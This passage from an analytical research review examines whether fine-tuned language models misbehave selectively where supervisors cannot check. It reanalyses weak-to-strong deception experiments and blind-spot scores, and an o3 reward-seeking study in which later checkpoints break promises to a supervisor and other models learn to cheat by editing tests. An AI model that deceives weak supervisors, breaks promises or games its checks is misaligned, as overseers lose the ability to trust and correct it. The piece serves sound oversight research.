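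Such a penalty also needs no labels, so the Python reviewer could apply it to Rust prompts without reading any Rust. But it would limit improvement as well as decline. In the example with two outputs, it would keep the second output near 0.8 whether the correct value was 0.8 or 1.6.

Kaczér and colleagues got their best results from a form of mixed training, which did poorly for Azarbal and colleagues. They chose the good examples carefully. For each candidate answer they compared the loss of a normal model with the average loss of several models that they had deliberately misaligned:

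score = (misaligned loss − normal loss) / (normal loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, and one with losses of 2.2 and 2.0 scores about 0.1. Training on high-scoring answers works against the change that causes misalignment, whereas a randomly chosen good answer may be almost as likely under a misaligned model. They also left out refusals, which scored highly but made the model's ordinary answers less coherent.

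The choice of examples also mattered in a simpler test by Azarbal and colleagues, who taught a Gemma model to name a color from a point and a trigger word, then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions. The model's accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually fixed little beyond that word, but adding examples with five words from one category often improved accuracy on other categories too. Words for negative emotions, the closest in meaning to the changed category, were the hardest to protect.

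### Conditions that favor drift

The better a model performs a task before fine-tuning, the more its performance can worsen through drift. For example, a model that writes good Rust can get worse by a larger amount than one that can hardly write Rust.

The source of the training answers is the best-supported risk factor. Both studies of forgetting found more damage when the answers came from outside the model than when the model kept generating its own, and both ruled out several other explanations. Training on Python demonstrations that a reviewer wrote in her own style is therefore riskier for the model's Rust than training on her choices between programs the model has just written. Training more aggressively also adds to the risk. In Chen and colleagues' supervised runs, a higher learning rate improved the target task but often caused severe forgetting.

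A second risk is underdetermination, where the training data fits more than one rule. In the math experiment, one such rule was to agree with the user. If every fix users suggest in the Python data is correct, the model may learn to accept suggested fixes in Rust without checking them. That particular rule would no longer fit the data if it included Python cases with wrong suggestions, which the reviewer can label herself.

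Fine-tuning on Python prompts will probably change the model's behavior most on Rust prompts that it represents similarly, for better or worse. Behavior on less similar prompts can also get worse, since forgetting can affect tasks that barely resemble the new one. The risk is greatest when training includes neither a few labeled Rust examples nor a penalty for departing from the starting model.

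## Whether missing correction alone can look like selective misbehavior

A fine-tuned model can write worse Rust than Python even if training never made its Rust worse. For example, the starting model may make mistakes in both languages, while the reviewer can read only Python. Training removes most of the Python mistakes, but only some of that improvement transfers to Rust, so most of the remaining mistakes are in the language the reviewer can't check. Someone who tested only the finished model would see what looks like selective misbehavior, and might conclude that the model had learned which language the reviewer can read.

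### 600 checked inputs and 400 unchecked ones

Suppose there are 600 checked inputs and 400 unchecked ones, and the starting model gets 30% of each wrong. That is 180 + 120 = 300 errors, 40% of them on unchecked inputs. Fine-tuning then lowers the error rate to 3% on the checked inputs and 15% on the unchecked ones. The model now makes 18 + 60 = 78 errors, 77% of them on unchecked inputs. The share of errors on unchecked inputs has nearly doubled, even though the error rate on those inputs has halved.

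The table compares this case with others in which the checked error rate also falls to 3%:

| Case | Errors on checked inputs | Errors on unchecked inputs | Unchecked share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 180 | 120 | 40% |
| Full transfer | 18 | 12 | 40% |
| Partial transfer | 18 | 60 | 77% |
| No transfer | 18 | 120 | 87% |
| Drift to a 45% error rate | 18 | 180 | 91% |

The share of errors that fall on unchecked inputs is a poor measure of harm. It differs by only four points between no transfer and drift, although the model makes 60 more unchecked errors under drift. It can also rise while the model improves. If more training lowered the error rate from 3% to 1% on checked inputs and from 15% to 10% on unchecked inputs, 46 errors would remain, but 87% of them would be on unchecked inputs.

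The example assumes that training introduces no new errors. A fall from 120 unchecked errors to 60 could also mean that training fixed 75 and introduced 15. Missing correction explains why old errors survive but not why new ones appear, so a researcher needs to compare the two models' answers on each input as well as their error rates.

### How well the premises hold

The argument works only if the starting model already makes mistakes on unchecked inputs. Starting models usually do when the task takes a difficult skill. StarCoderBase, for example, failed most of its Python and Rust problems before its extra training. A starting model can also behave badly. The model that Tice and colleagues pretrained on ordinary text chose the bad action in at least 40% of their scenarios. But if a starting model almost never deceives its users, missing correction can't explain why it often deceives them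 after fine-tuning.

A model may also start out right about things its supervisor doesn't know. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. It considers complementary knowledge as a possible explanation, meaning that each model knows things the other doesn't. By this reasoning, if the student already answers an input well and the supervisor gives it no label, the answer should stay good. But if the student needs labels to bring out what it knows, its answers may stay bad.

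Errors can be concentrated on unchecked inputs even before training, because inputs that are hard for the supervisor are often hard for the model too. Suppose the model starts with a 20% error rate on the 600 checked inputs and 45% on the 400 unchecked ones, which gives 120 and 180 errors. If training removed nine-tenths of the errors in each group, 12 and 18 would remain, so 60% of the errors would still be on unchecked inputs.

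The argument also assumes that labels remove errors where they are informative and do nothing elsewhere. A weak supervisor's wrong labels break this assumption because they can teach the model new errors, not just leave existing ones uncorrected. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong students often learn their supervisor's errors. *Trust Functions* cites earlier work in which confidently wrong labels destabilized training when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

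Evidence that transfer is incomplete is stronger, though its extent varies widely. Kordi and colleagues found limited transfer between difficulty levels, and it was no broader in larger models. They also describe earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who found that training on easy data did not always help language models with hard problems but could help reward models. In reinforcement learning, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained five models on problems of five difficulty levels. The models trained on the hardest levels could also solve simple problems, but those trained on easier levels did not generalize to harder ones. This is a problem for supervisors, who can usually check the easier work.

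### Inputs that a weak supervisor leaves unlabeled

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies how well a student model does on inputs that its supervisor did not label. In the paper's example, the supervisor is a pair of rules that label a document's sentiment as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". Any other document gets no label.

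A student that only counts words could fit all of these labels by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word a weight of zero. It would then do no better than chance on the unlabeled documents. A student that starts from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of text, does reasonably well on those documents. Both students learn from the same labels, so the difference comes from how they represent text and how they are trained.

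Lang and colleagues prove limits on the student's errors using a property they call *expansion*. Each input has neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same sentence. Expansion means that any large enough set of unlabeled inputs has many correctly labeled neighbors. If the student usually gives neighbors the same answer, then being wrong about many unlabeled inputs would also make it wrong about many labeled ones, which training discourages.

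A simplified case shows how the limit works. Suppose the student always gives neighbors the same answer. Suppose also that any group making up a share e of the unlabeled inputs has neighbors, with the same true answers, that make up at least a share c × e of the correctly labeled inputs. If the student is wrong about a share e of the unlabeled inputs, it is then wrong about at least c × e of the labeled ones, so

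unlabeled error ≤ labeled error / c

With a labeled error of 3% and c = 0.2, the unlabeled error can be as high as 15%, as in the earlier example. If c were 1, it could be no higher than 3%. The published theorems are more general and require the student's predictions to agree on neighboring inputs only on average. Incomplete transfer is therefore common but not inevitable, and a supervisor who can't label some inputs may still get good behavior on them if those inputs have enough labeled neighbors.

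### The weak-to-strong deception experiments

Yang and colleagues claim that when a weak model supervises a strong one that has to satisfy two conflicting goals, the strong model gives up good behavior mainly where its supervisor won't detect the lapse. They call this weak-to-strong deception and treat it as worse than incomplete transfer. Their paper is probably the most direct experimental case for selective misbehavior in this setting.

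The main goal in their experiments is harmlessness. Each example is a prompt with one harmless and one harmful answer, and the model has to favor the harmless one. They split the CAI-Harmless dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples each. They train the weak model on one set, have it label another for the student, and use the third for testing.

They trained each student under three conditions:

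- **No conflict.** The student learns only from the weak model's labels.
- **Explicit conflict.** Whenever the student favors the harmful answer, an extra loss pushes it further that way. This imitates a second supervisor who prefers harm.
- **Implicit conflict.** The student also trains on 4,000 correctly labeled examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness because a helpful answer to a dangerous request may be harmful.

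Adding a second goal usually makes the student lose some right answers on the first. Yang and colleagues call this loss the *conflict tax*. It consists of the inputs that the student trained without conflict gets right and the student trained with conflict gets wrong.

They sort the test inputs into four regions by what each model knows. A model "knows" an input if a copy trained on correct labels gives the right answer a confidence of at least 0.75. They then propose an order in which a student that remains under its supervisor's control should lose right answers:

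| | The weak model knows | The weak model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The strong model knows | Third | Last |
| The strong model does not know | Second | First |

Losses where neither model knows the answer are the least surprising. Losses where only the strong model knows it are the most worrying, because the student could have done better and the supervisor can't tell. The *deception score* is the share of the conflict tax that falls in this region:

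score = (lost answers that only the strong model knows) / (all lost answers)

If the student loses 100 right answers because of the second goal and 40 of them are in this region, the score is 0.4. The score would also be 0.4 if the student lost only 10 right answers and 4 of them were in this region, so it doesn't measure how many right answers were lost overall.

Two of these definitions affect how to read the results. The strong model that "knows" an input is a separate copy trained on correct labels, so the student itself may never have learned to use the same knowledge. The weak model "does not know" an input if its confidence in the right answer is below 0.75, which covers both inputs it is unsure about and inputs it gets confidently wrong.

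### Stronger students and higher scores

In the first set of experiments, GPT-2 and OPT models of various sizes learned to score answers, as reward models do. Most students were more accurate than their supervisors, as in earlier weak-to-strong experiments. All the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. Stronger students had higher deception scores when the supervisor was held fixed, and stronger supervisors led to lower scores when the student was held fixed.

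The researchers then trained models to generate preferred answers, using SimPO, a preference training method that compares two answers by their average log-probability per token. They added Mistral-7B and, in further tests, Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. The scores followed the same pattern, as did scores from direct preference optimization. In this setting, however, students of the weakest supervisors were less accurate than their supervisors. The pattern also appeared in a small test with honesty as the main goal, which used 400 examples for each stage. Each result comes from a single training run.

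A stronger student could have a higher score for two reasons. It might give up more answers that its supervisor can't judge, or there might simply be more inputs that only the strong model knows. Yang and colleagues checked this by comparing the deception score with the region's share of all test inputs. The figures below are for students supervised by GPT-2-XL:

| Student | Region's share of test inputs | Score, explicit conflict | Score, implicit conflict |
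|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

They argue that the scores grow faster than the region, particularly under explicit conflict, so the main cause is probably that stronger models are more prone to deceive. The explicit-conflict results fit this argument. Dividing each score by the region's share gives 1.3, 2.3 and 3.4, so the losses became more concentrated as the student got stronger.

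The same division for implicit conflict gives 2.4, 2.3 and 2.4. Both the score and the region roughly doubled from the weakest student to the strongest, so the growth of the region can account for the whole increase in the score. This matters because implicit conflict is the more realistic condition, since it uses ordinary helpfulness data instead of a reward for harm.

The ratio may be constant because all three students had the same supervisor, so the set of inputs that the supervisor didn't know was the same for all of them. If every lost answer came from this set, spread evenly across it, the score would be the fraction of the set that the strong model knows. That fraction is the region's share of test inputs divided by the set's share, so a set containing about 43% of the test inputs would give a ratio of about 2.3 for every student. A stronger student would then have a higher score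 because its truth-trained copy knows more, not because the student loses different answers.

### The result without a conflict

Yang and colleagues also looked for deception that occurs without a conflicting goal. They took the inputs that the strong model got right after training on correct labels but wrong after training on weak labels, and measured how many were within the strong model's knowledge but outside the weak model's. This *absolute deception score* was well above zero in most cases and rose with the strong model's capability, though it was lower than the score with a conflicting goal.

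The paper describes this result as ambiguous because a stronger student's known inputs may include a larger share of the weak model's labeling errors. It can't fully separate this cause from more active deception.

The ambiguity is serious because even a student that copied its supervisor perfectly could score as deceptive. It would be wrong only where the supervisor's confidence in the right answer is below 0.5. That is under the 0.75 cutoff, so every error would be on an input the supervisor "does not know". Suppose the truth-trained strong model gets 200 of these inputs right, 100 of them with a confidence of at least 0.75. The absolute deception score is then 0.5. If a stronger model got the same 200 right but had that much confidence in 160, the score would be 0.8. The two students would still give identical answers, and both would have done exactly what their labels trained them to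 do.

### Where the explicit-conflict errors settle

The explicit-conflict experiments have a similar ordinary explanation, at least for reward models. The derivation below is new, but it uses only the loss given in Yang and colleagues' paper, applied to one training example at a time.

Let p be the weak model's confidence in the harmless answer, which serves as the label, and let M be the student's confidence in it. While M is below 0.5, the loss is

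L = −p log M − (1 − p) log(1 − M) − α log(1 − M)

The first two terms train the student to match the label. The last term is the conflict, which pushes M toward 0 with strength α and is absent when M is above 0.5. The paper's main experiments use α = 0.5.

The student stops moving when the slope of the loss is zero:

−p/M + (1 − p + α)/(1 − M) = 0

Multiplying out gives p = M(1 + α), so the resting point is

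M = p / (1 + α) = p / 1.5

The conflict term disappears when M is above 0.5, so this resting point exists only if p/1.5 < 0.5, which means p < 0.75. If the label is higher than that, the pull toward it is stronger than the conflict all the way up to 0.5. M then passes 0.5 and, with the conflict term gone, continues up to the label.

For labels between 0.5 and 0.75 there are two resting points, one on each side of 0.5. A student that starts above 0.5 settles at the label, while one that starts below gets stuck there:

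| Weak label, p | Student without conflict | Student with conflict, starting below 0.5 | Part of the conflict tax? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45, wrong | 0.30, wrong | No |
| 0.60 | 0.60, right | 0.40, wrong | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.70, right | 0.47, wrong | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.80, right | 0.80, right | No |

An input belongs to the conflict tax only if the student without conflict gets it right, which requires a label above 0.5, and the student with conflict gets it wrong, which requires a label below 0.75. The paper's main cutoff for what the weak model knows is also 0.75, so in this calculation the whole conflict tax falls on inputs the weak model "does not know". This result comes from the size of α, since the upper threshold is (1 + α)/2, which equals 0.75 only when α is 0.5.

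The deception score would then be the fraction of these lost answers that the truth-trained strong model knows. A stronger model usually knows more of them, so the score would rise with the model's strength even if the lost answers stayed the same.

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that, because the labels contain the weak model's confidence, the student can perceive what its supervisor knows and choose to sacrifice the rest. The labels do contain this information, but the derivation does not require the student to make such a choice. A label of 0.6 pulls the student toward the right answer less strongly than a label of 0.9, so the same opposing push can overcome the first and not the second.

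Changing the cutoff does not settle the question. The researchers found the same pattern with cutoffs of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, but the derivation also predicts little change, because every label between 0.5 and 0.75 is below 0.80 and 0.85, and most of that range is below 0.70.

The derivation has serious limits. It assumes that confidence on each example can be adjusted independently, but a real network uses the same weights for all examples. The students also made only one pass through the data, so they may not have reached these resting points. Finally, the deception score comes from test inputs that the students never trained on. The explanation applies to those inputs only if the students treat them much as they treated similar training inputs with similar labels, which is plausible but not proven by the calculation.

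It also doesn't cover the preference experiments, where the student sees which answer the weak model chose but not how confident it was. Explicit conflict works differently there. It adds half-strength training toward the wrong answer whenever the student currently favors that answer. For a single example under SimPO, this extra term can't overcome a correct weak label, but it reinforces a wrong one once the student has learned it. Every input with a wrong weak label also counts as one the weak model "does not know". Miscorrection could therefore contribute to the high explicit-conflict scores in these experiments, though this doesn't explain why the losses became more concentrated in stronger students.

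### Narrow margins under implicit conflict

Under implicit conflict, no term in the loss rewards harmful answers. But the helpfulness examples change weights that the student also uses to judge harm, which can lower its confidence in some harmless answers. An answer with a confidence of 0.55 becomes wrong after a much smaller drop than one with a confidence of 0.95. If training on weak labels leaves the student less confident where the supervisor is unsure or wrong, the helpfulness data will make more of its right answers wrong there than elsewhere.

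A case that Yang and colleagues present as an example of deception fits this account. A user asks about ways to steal electricity from a utility company. The harmless answer suggests assistance programs and legal ways to save energy, while the harmful one lists methods of theft. The supervisor was GPT-2 and the student was Mistral-7B:

| Model | Confidence in the harmless answer |
|---|---|
| Weak model, trained on correct labels | 0.43 |
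| Strong model, trained on correct labels | 0.99 |
| Student, no conflict | 0.53 |
| Student, implicit conflict | 0.30 |

The student without conflict was far below the strong model's 0.99. It was right by a margin of only 0.03, so a modest effect from the helpfulness data was enough to make it wrong. Weak supervision had not brought out what training on correct labels could. The mistake looks deliberate because the strong model's 0.99 suggests that this is something the student can reliably get right.

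One example can't show that narrow margins explain most of the lost answers. A researcher could test this by comparing inputs on which the student without conflict is equally confident. If narrow margins are the whole explanation, the weak model's knowledge should make little difference to which of these answers the student loses.

The experiments also don't measure ordinary variation between runs. Two students trained on the same data in different orders would disagree on some inputs, mostly those with confidences near 0.5. Treating one as the reference and the other as the conflict student would probably give a positive deception score even without any conflict. Yang and colleagues take any positive score as evidence that deception exists, but this comparison would show how much of the score is noise.

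### Training only on correct, confident labels

If the student learns the gaps in its supervisor's knowledge from the supervisor's mistakes, removing those mistakes should reduce deception. Yang and colleagues tested this under implicit conflict in the preference setting. They removed every example on which the weak model's confidence in the right answer was below 0.75 and trained the student on the rest, with an equal number of helpfulness examples. Deception scores did not reliably fall. They conclude that some deeper mechanism lets strong models detect the limits of their supervisors' knowledge, and suggest that a student might infer these limits from how the remaining examples are distributed across subjects.

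Missing correction suggests another interpretation of the same test. Removing the uncertain and wrong labels leaves those inputs with no labels rather than better ones. The student now trains on the inputs its supervisor knows, as the Python reviewer's model trains on Python. Its accuracy on the other inputs depends on how well that training transfers, while the helpfulness data still affects all inputs. If transfer is incomplete, the student's margins will remain narrowest on the unlabeled inputs, and most of the answers it loses will still be on those inputs.

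The test shows that wrong labels aren't necessary for the pattern. It also shows that the 0.75 derivation can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern remained when no label was below 0.75. But it can't distinguish a student that has inferred its supervisor's limits from one that has received no correction beyond them. Yang and colleagues expected the same filter to work for explicit conflict, since the student would rarely make the mistakes that trigger the extra loss. The derivation predicts this too.

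In other work on weak supervision, Shi and colleagues report that filtering out incorrect labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student worse at hard ones. Their method improves both the questions and the labels. On two math benchmarks, it recovered much more of the performance gap than ordinary weak supervision did, and as much as 100% for some models. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model decides when it needs a weak label. This worked better than earlier methods in the paper's experiments, but the paper cites the deception results as a reason to doubt that the model's decisions will always be reliable.

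Yang and colleagues tried two more remedies. One multiplied the loss on each weak label p by |2p − 1|, which is 0 for a label of 0.5 and 0.8 for 0.9. This had little effect on the deception scores. The weighting reduces the harm from unreliable labels, but it also reduces whatever correction they provide, while the helpfulness data keeps its full weight. If missing correction is part of the cause, there is no reason to expect this weighting to help much.

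The other remedy, bootstrapping, worked somewhat better. The weak model first taught a model of intermediate strength, which then taught Mistral-7B. Accuracy improved, and deception scores were consistently lower but not zero. The researchers suggest that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some cases the weak model's doesn't, which makes it harder for the student to deceive. But better labels would correct more of the student's errors whether or not the student represents its supervisor's knowledge, so the improvement fits both accounts.

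### A second way to measure blind spots

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) measured a related pattern without adding a conflicting goal. Its "blind-spot deception" score is the share of a student's errors on which the student is confidently wrong and the weak model is unsure. In the main results, the student counts as confidently wrong if its confidence in the right answer is below 0.25, and the weak model counts as unsure if its confidence in the right answer is between 0.25 and 0.75. Unlike the earlier score, this one leaves out inputs that the weak model gets confidently wrong.

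They trained Llama-family models on two datasets of human preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and varied whether each model learned by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning:

| Weak model's training | Student's training | Score on PKU-SafeRLHF | Score on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Supervised | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Supervised | Reinforcement | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement | Supervised | 0.006 | 0.040 |
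| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 0.457 | 0.073 |

The scores range from almost none to nearly half of all errors. Students trained by reinforcement learning had higher scores in every comparison, but the kind of weak model that led to the highest score varied by dataset. Osooli and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on both the student and where the weak model is unsure. They describe their evidence as exploratory because it covers only eight settings.

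The best predictor of the score was how widely the student's confidences varied, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Some of this relationship is built into the measure. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the standard deviation of the confidences was about 0.12 for the student in the first row and 0.30 for the student in the last row. If most confidences are near 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.12, few can fall below 0.25, so a student can make many errors and still score close to zero. When a student's confidences are more extreme, more of its errors can count.

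The score also doesn't account for how often the weak model is unsure. Suppose it is unsure about 45% of all inputs, and the student's errors are all confident and spread evenly across inputs. The score would be 0.45, even though the student's errors had no relation to the weak model's knowledge. To show that confident errors are more common where the weak model is unsure, a researcher would need to compare the student's rate of such errors on those inputs with its rate on the rest. Without that comparison and the starting model's answers, the score of 0.457 is not evidence that training made the student selectively worse.

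### What missing correction cannot explain

Missing correction and incomplete transfer are enough to make a finished model look as if it misbehaves selectively. Together they can produce a large gap between its error rates on checked and unchecked inputs, and leave most of its remaining errors on inputs the supervisor can't judge. They can also make this concentration increase as training continues or as the supervisor gets better at correcting what it does understand.

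Missing correction alone can't explain errors that the starting model didn't make. If the error rate on unchecked inputs in the first example had risen from 30% to 45%, at least 60 errors would be new. They could come from drift caused by fitting the checked inputs, from miscorrection or from a competing pressure. Chance differences between samples of the model's answers might account for a few of them, but would rarely account for 60.

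Missing correction alone also cannot explain the results of the conflict experiments, because the deception score counts answers that one student gets right and another gets wrong. Both students had the same weak labels, so apart from chance, the difference must come from the conflicting goal. Missing or weak correction can then influence which answers the goal causes the student to get wrong. Together, the two causes could produce the pattern even if the student never represents what its supervisor knows.

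These comparisons do not show whether either student got worse than its starting model. In the reward-model experiments, the researchers added a new output layer to each pretrained model, so it had no useful preferences about harm before training. A student could get some answers wrong because of the conflict and still be far better than its starting model. Calling those errors drift would require comparing the student with its starting model, which the deception score doesn't do.

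Yang and colleagues' strongest evidence for supervisor modeling is the rise in concentration under explicit conflict, from 1.3 to 3.4 times the region's share. The region's growth doesn't explain that rise, and the calculation for reward models doesn't apply to it. But the evidence comes from only three students with one training run each, and concentration did not rise similarly under implicit conflict. The experiments also didn't change what the supervisor could judge while keeping the inputs and the amount of correction the same. In the gridworld, by contrast, a visible flag marked what the supervisor could detect, and the agent's behavior depended on that flag.

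## Experiments that separate missing correction from knowledge of the supervisor

A language model usually has no flag, like the one in the gridworld, that shows what its supervisor can detect. To test whether a model uses knowledge of its supervisor, a researcher has to change that knowledge while keeping the history of correction the same. Most of the obvious experiments change both or neither.

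The table shows how five tests apply to the model whose reviewer reads Python but not Rust. "Missing correction" here includes incomplete transfer from the Python labels.

| Test | Missing correction predicts | Supervisor modeling predicts | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare its Rust with the starting model's and a fully labeled control's | No worse than the starting model's, often worse than the control's | Worse than the control's, perhaps worse than the starting model's | Only if its Rust gets worse, which drift can also cause |
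| Delete as many labels at random instead of all the Rust labels | Better Rust | Better Rust | No |
| Remove a competing pressure | Better Rust, if the pressure was doing the damage | Better Rust, if the pressure was the motive | No |
| Retrain under a reviewer who reads Rust but not Python | Errors move to Python | Errors move to Python | No |
| Change only what the model is told about its reviewer | No change | More errors in the language that the described reviewer can't read | Yes |

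### Starting models and fully labeled controls

Suppose the starting model fails 30% of Rust problems. Training on the reviewer's Python labels lowers this to 20%, while a control copy trained on good labels in both languages reaches 5%. Either account can explain the 15-point gap between the two trained models. The model trained on Python labels may never have received the correction it needed, or it may have learned to write better Rust but do so only when someone can check.

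If the model's Rust instead gets worse than the starting model's, the cause could be drift rather than the model exploiting the reviewer's ignorance. Drift can cause such a decline even in a simple network with no way to represent a reviewer, like the one in the feature distortion example.

### Deleting labels at random

Suppose a reviewer who reads both languages labels 600 Python prompts and 400 Rust prompts. Deleting all the Rust labels reproduces the gap left by the original reviewer. Deleting 400 labels at random leaves about 360 in Python and 240 in Rust, so the model still gets plenty of direct correction in Rust.

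Both accounts predict that the model will write better Rust if labels are deleted at random. The missing-correction account predicts this because the remaining Rust labels also correct the model's behavior on similar unlabeled prompts, and the supervisor-modeling account because the reviewer no longer has a recognizable blind spot for the model to exploit. An improvement therefore doesn't rule out supervisor modeling, as the gridworld shows. The network there learned to exploit missing flags under the naive rewards, but it went to DIAMOND in nearly every case when it trained on a random share of episodes with correct rewards.

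A better comparison would delete the labels from a block of Python prompts, such as all those about parsing dates. The block should match the Rust prompts in starting error rate and in gradient similarity to the remaining labeled prompts. The missing-correction explanation predicts similar results for date parsing and Rust. The supervisor-modeling explanation predicts worse results for Rust if the model has information that the reviewer can't read Rust and none suggesting that she can't judge date parsing. Any mismatch between the two blocks would weaken this test, and gradient similarity is only an approximate guide to transfer.

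### Removing the pressure or replacing the reviewer

If a length penalty seems to have made a model's Rust code worse, researchers could train a new copy from the same starting model without the penalty. If the new copy writes better Rust, the penalty contributed to the damage, but the improvement doesn't show how. The penalty may have affected Rust because no other reward opposed it, or the model may have used the reviewer's ignorance of Rust to save effort.

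In the gridworld without discounting, the agent would have no reason to head for an unflagged GHOST, but it could still read the flags and would still have a reason to avoid a flagged one. Removing the pressure can therefore remove the motive for misbehavior without removing the knowledge of the supervisor. If the misbehavior continues, the cause could be drift, incomplete transfer, or a motive from earlier training.

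Retraining under a reviewer with the opposite blind spot would not by itself show that the model knows its supervisor's limits. If the new reviewer reads Rust but not Python, the informative labels move from Python to Rust. A model that has never represented a reviewer would then also improve most in Rust, so its errors could move to Python anyway. For the same reason, the deception score can follow a supervisor's weaknesses even if the student does not know what they are.

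### Changing only the description of the reviewer

The most direct test uses one trained model and leaves its weights alone. Half of the prompts describe a reviewer who reads Python but not Rust, and half describe one who reads Rust but not Python. The programming problems are the same. Missing correction has already had its effect on the weights, so it predicts no difference between the descriptions. These invented error rates show what each account might predict:

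| Described reviewer | Missing correction: Python, Rust | Supervisor modeling: Python, Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only Python | 5%, 20% | 5%, 20% |
| Reads only Rust | 5%, 20% | 15%, 8% |

A useful measure is the fall in Rust errors plus the rise in Python errors when the described reviewer changes. It is 0 under missing correction and 12 + 10 = 22 points under supervisor modeling. If one description lowered errors by the same amount in both languages, the two parts would cancel.

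Mentioning a Rust expert in the prompt could still mislead the researcher, because the model might write more expert Rust to suit its audience. The researcher can control for this by mentioning the same expert in every prompt and changing only whether that person will check the program. Features that correlate with checkability, such as a file extension or an attached test suite, can also change a model's behavior, so the researcher has to keep them the same across descriptions. Running the same test on the model before fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning created the sensitivity to checking.

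Finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding a large one, because the model might not believe the description, or might recognize the test and behave well throughout.

### Training opposite beliefs into o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that keeps these claims out of the prompt. The full paper is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, wanted to measure *reward-seeking*, which they define as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. They show examples of models suspecting a test or a trap when the prompt states a grader's preference.

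They therefore trained the beliefs into the model with invented news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy of a model read that the grader preferred one coding style and that users preferred the opposite. Another copy read the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, because descriptions of AI systems obeying the grader might have led the model to imitate them. If f is a style and ¬f its opposite, the measure is

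gap = rate of f (grader wants f, users want ¬f) − rate of f (grader wants ¬f, users want f)

A model that uses style f 70% of the time regardless of the input has a gap of 0. A positive gap means the model shifts toward the style the grader prefers.

Giving the two parties conflicting preferences solved a problem from the early experiments, in which the documents described only one party's preference. In those experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A researcher could have mistakenly concluded that the model was trying to obey European law.

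The main experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other three parties grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from the documents.

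The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using the tool. One copy had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
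|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents. Documents describing a grader that favored task completion therefore changed its behavior little, while documents describing one that favored honesty made it much more honest. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than before reading them, perhaps because the documents made honesty more prominent. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two copies was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

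### How reliable the measurement is

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

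They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. For the choice between two ways of building a list, the gap in the grader's favor averaged 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the averages were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than those methods.

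The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. Models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence that not all such training produces reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup.

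### Preferences and blind spots

The o3 experiment changed what the model believed its grader wanted, but not what it believed the grader could detect. The large gap at the late checkpoint is good evidence that the model represented its grader and used that representation to choose its behavior. Supervisor modeling also requires the model to represent the limits of what the grader can see, and a model could follow its grader's preferences everywhere without ever considering whether the grader would notice a lapse.

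Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, expects competent reward-seekers to behave well under oversight and badly as soon as they predict that graders are absent, imperfect or exploitable. A model that values working Rust code for its own sake does not have this reason to change its behavior. The o3 experiment supports the premise that some models pursue a grader's approval, but it did not test Meinke's prediction about unchecked inputs.

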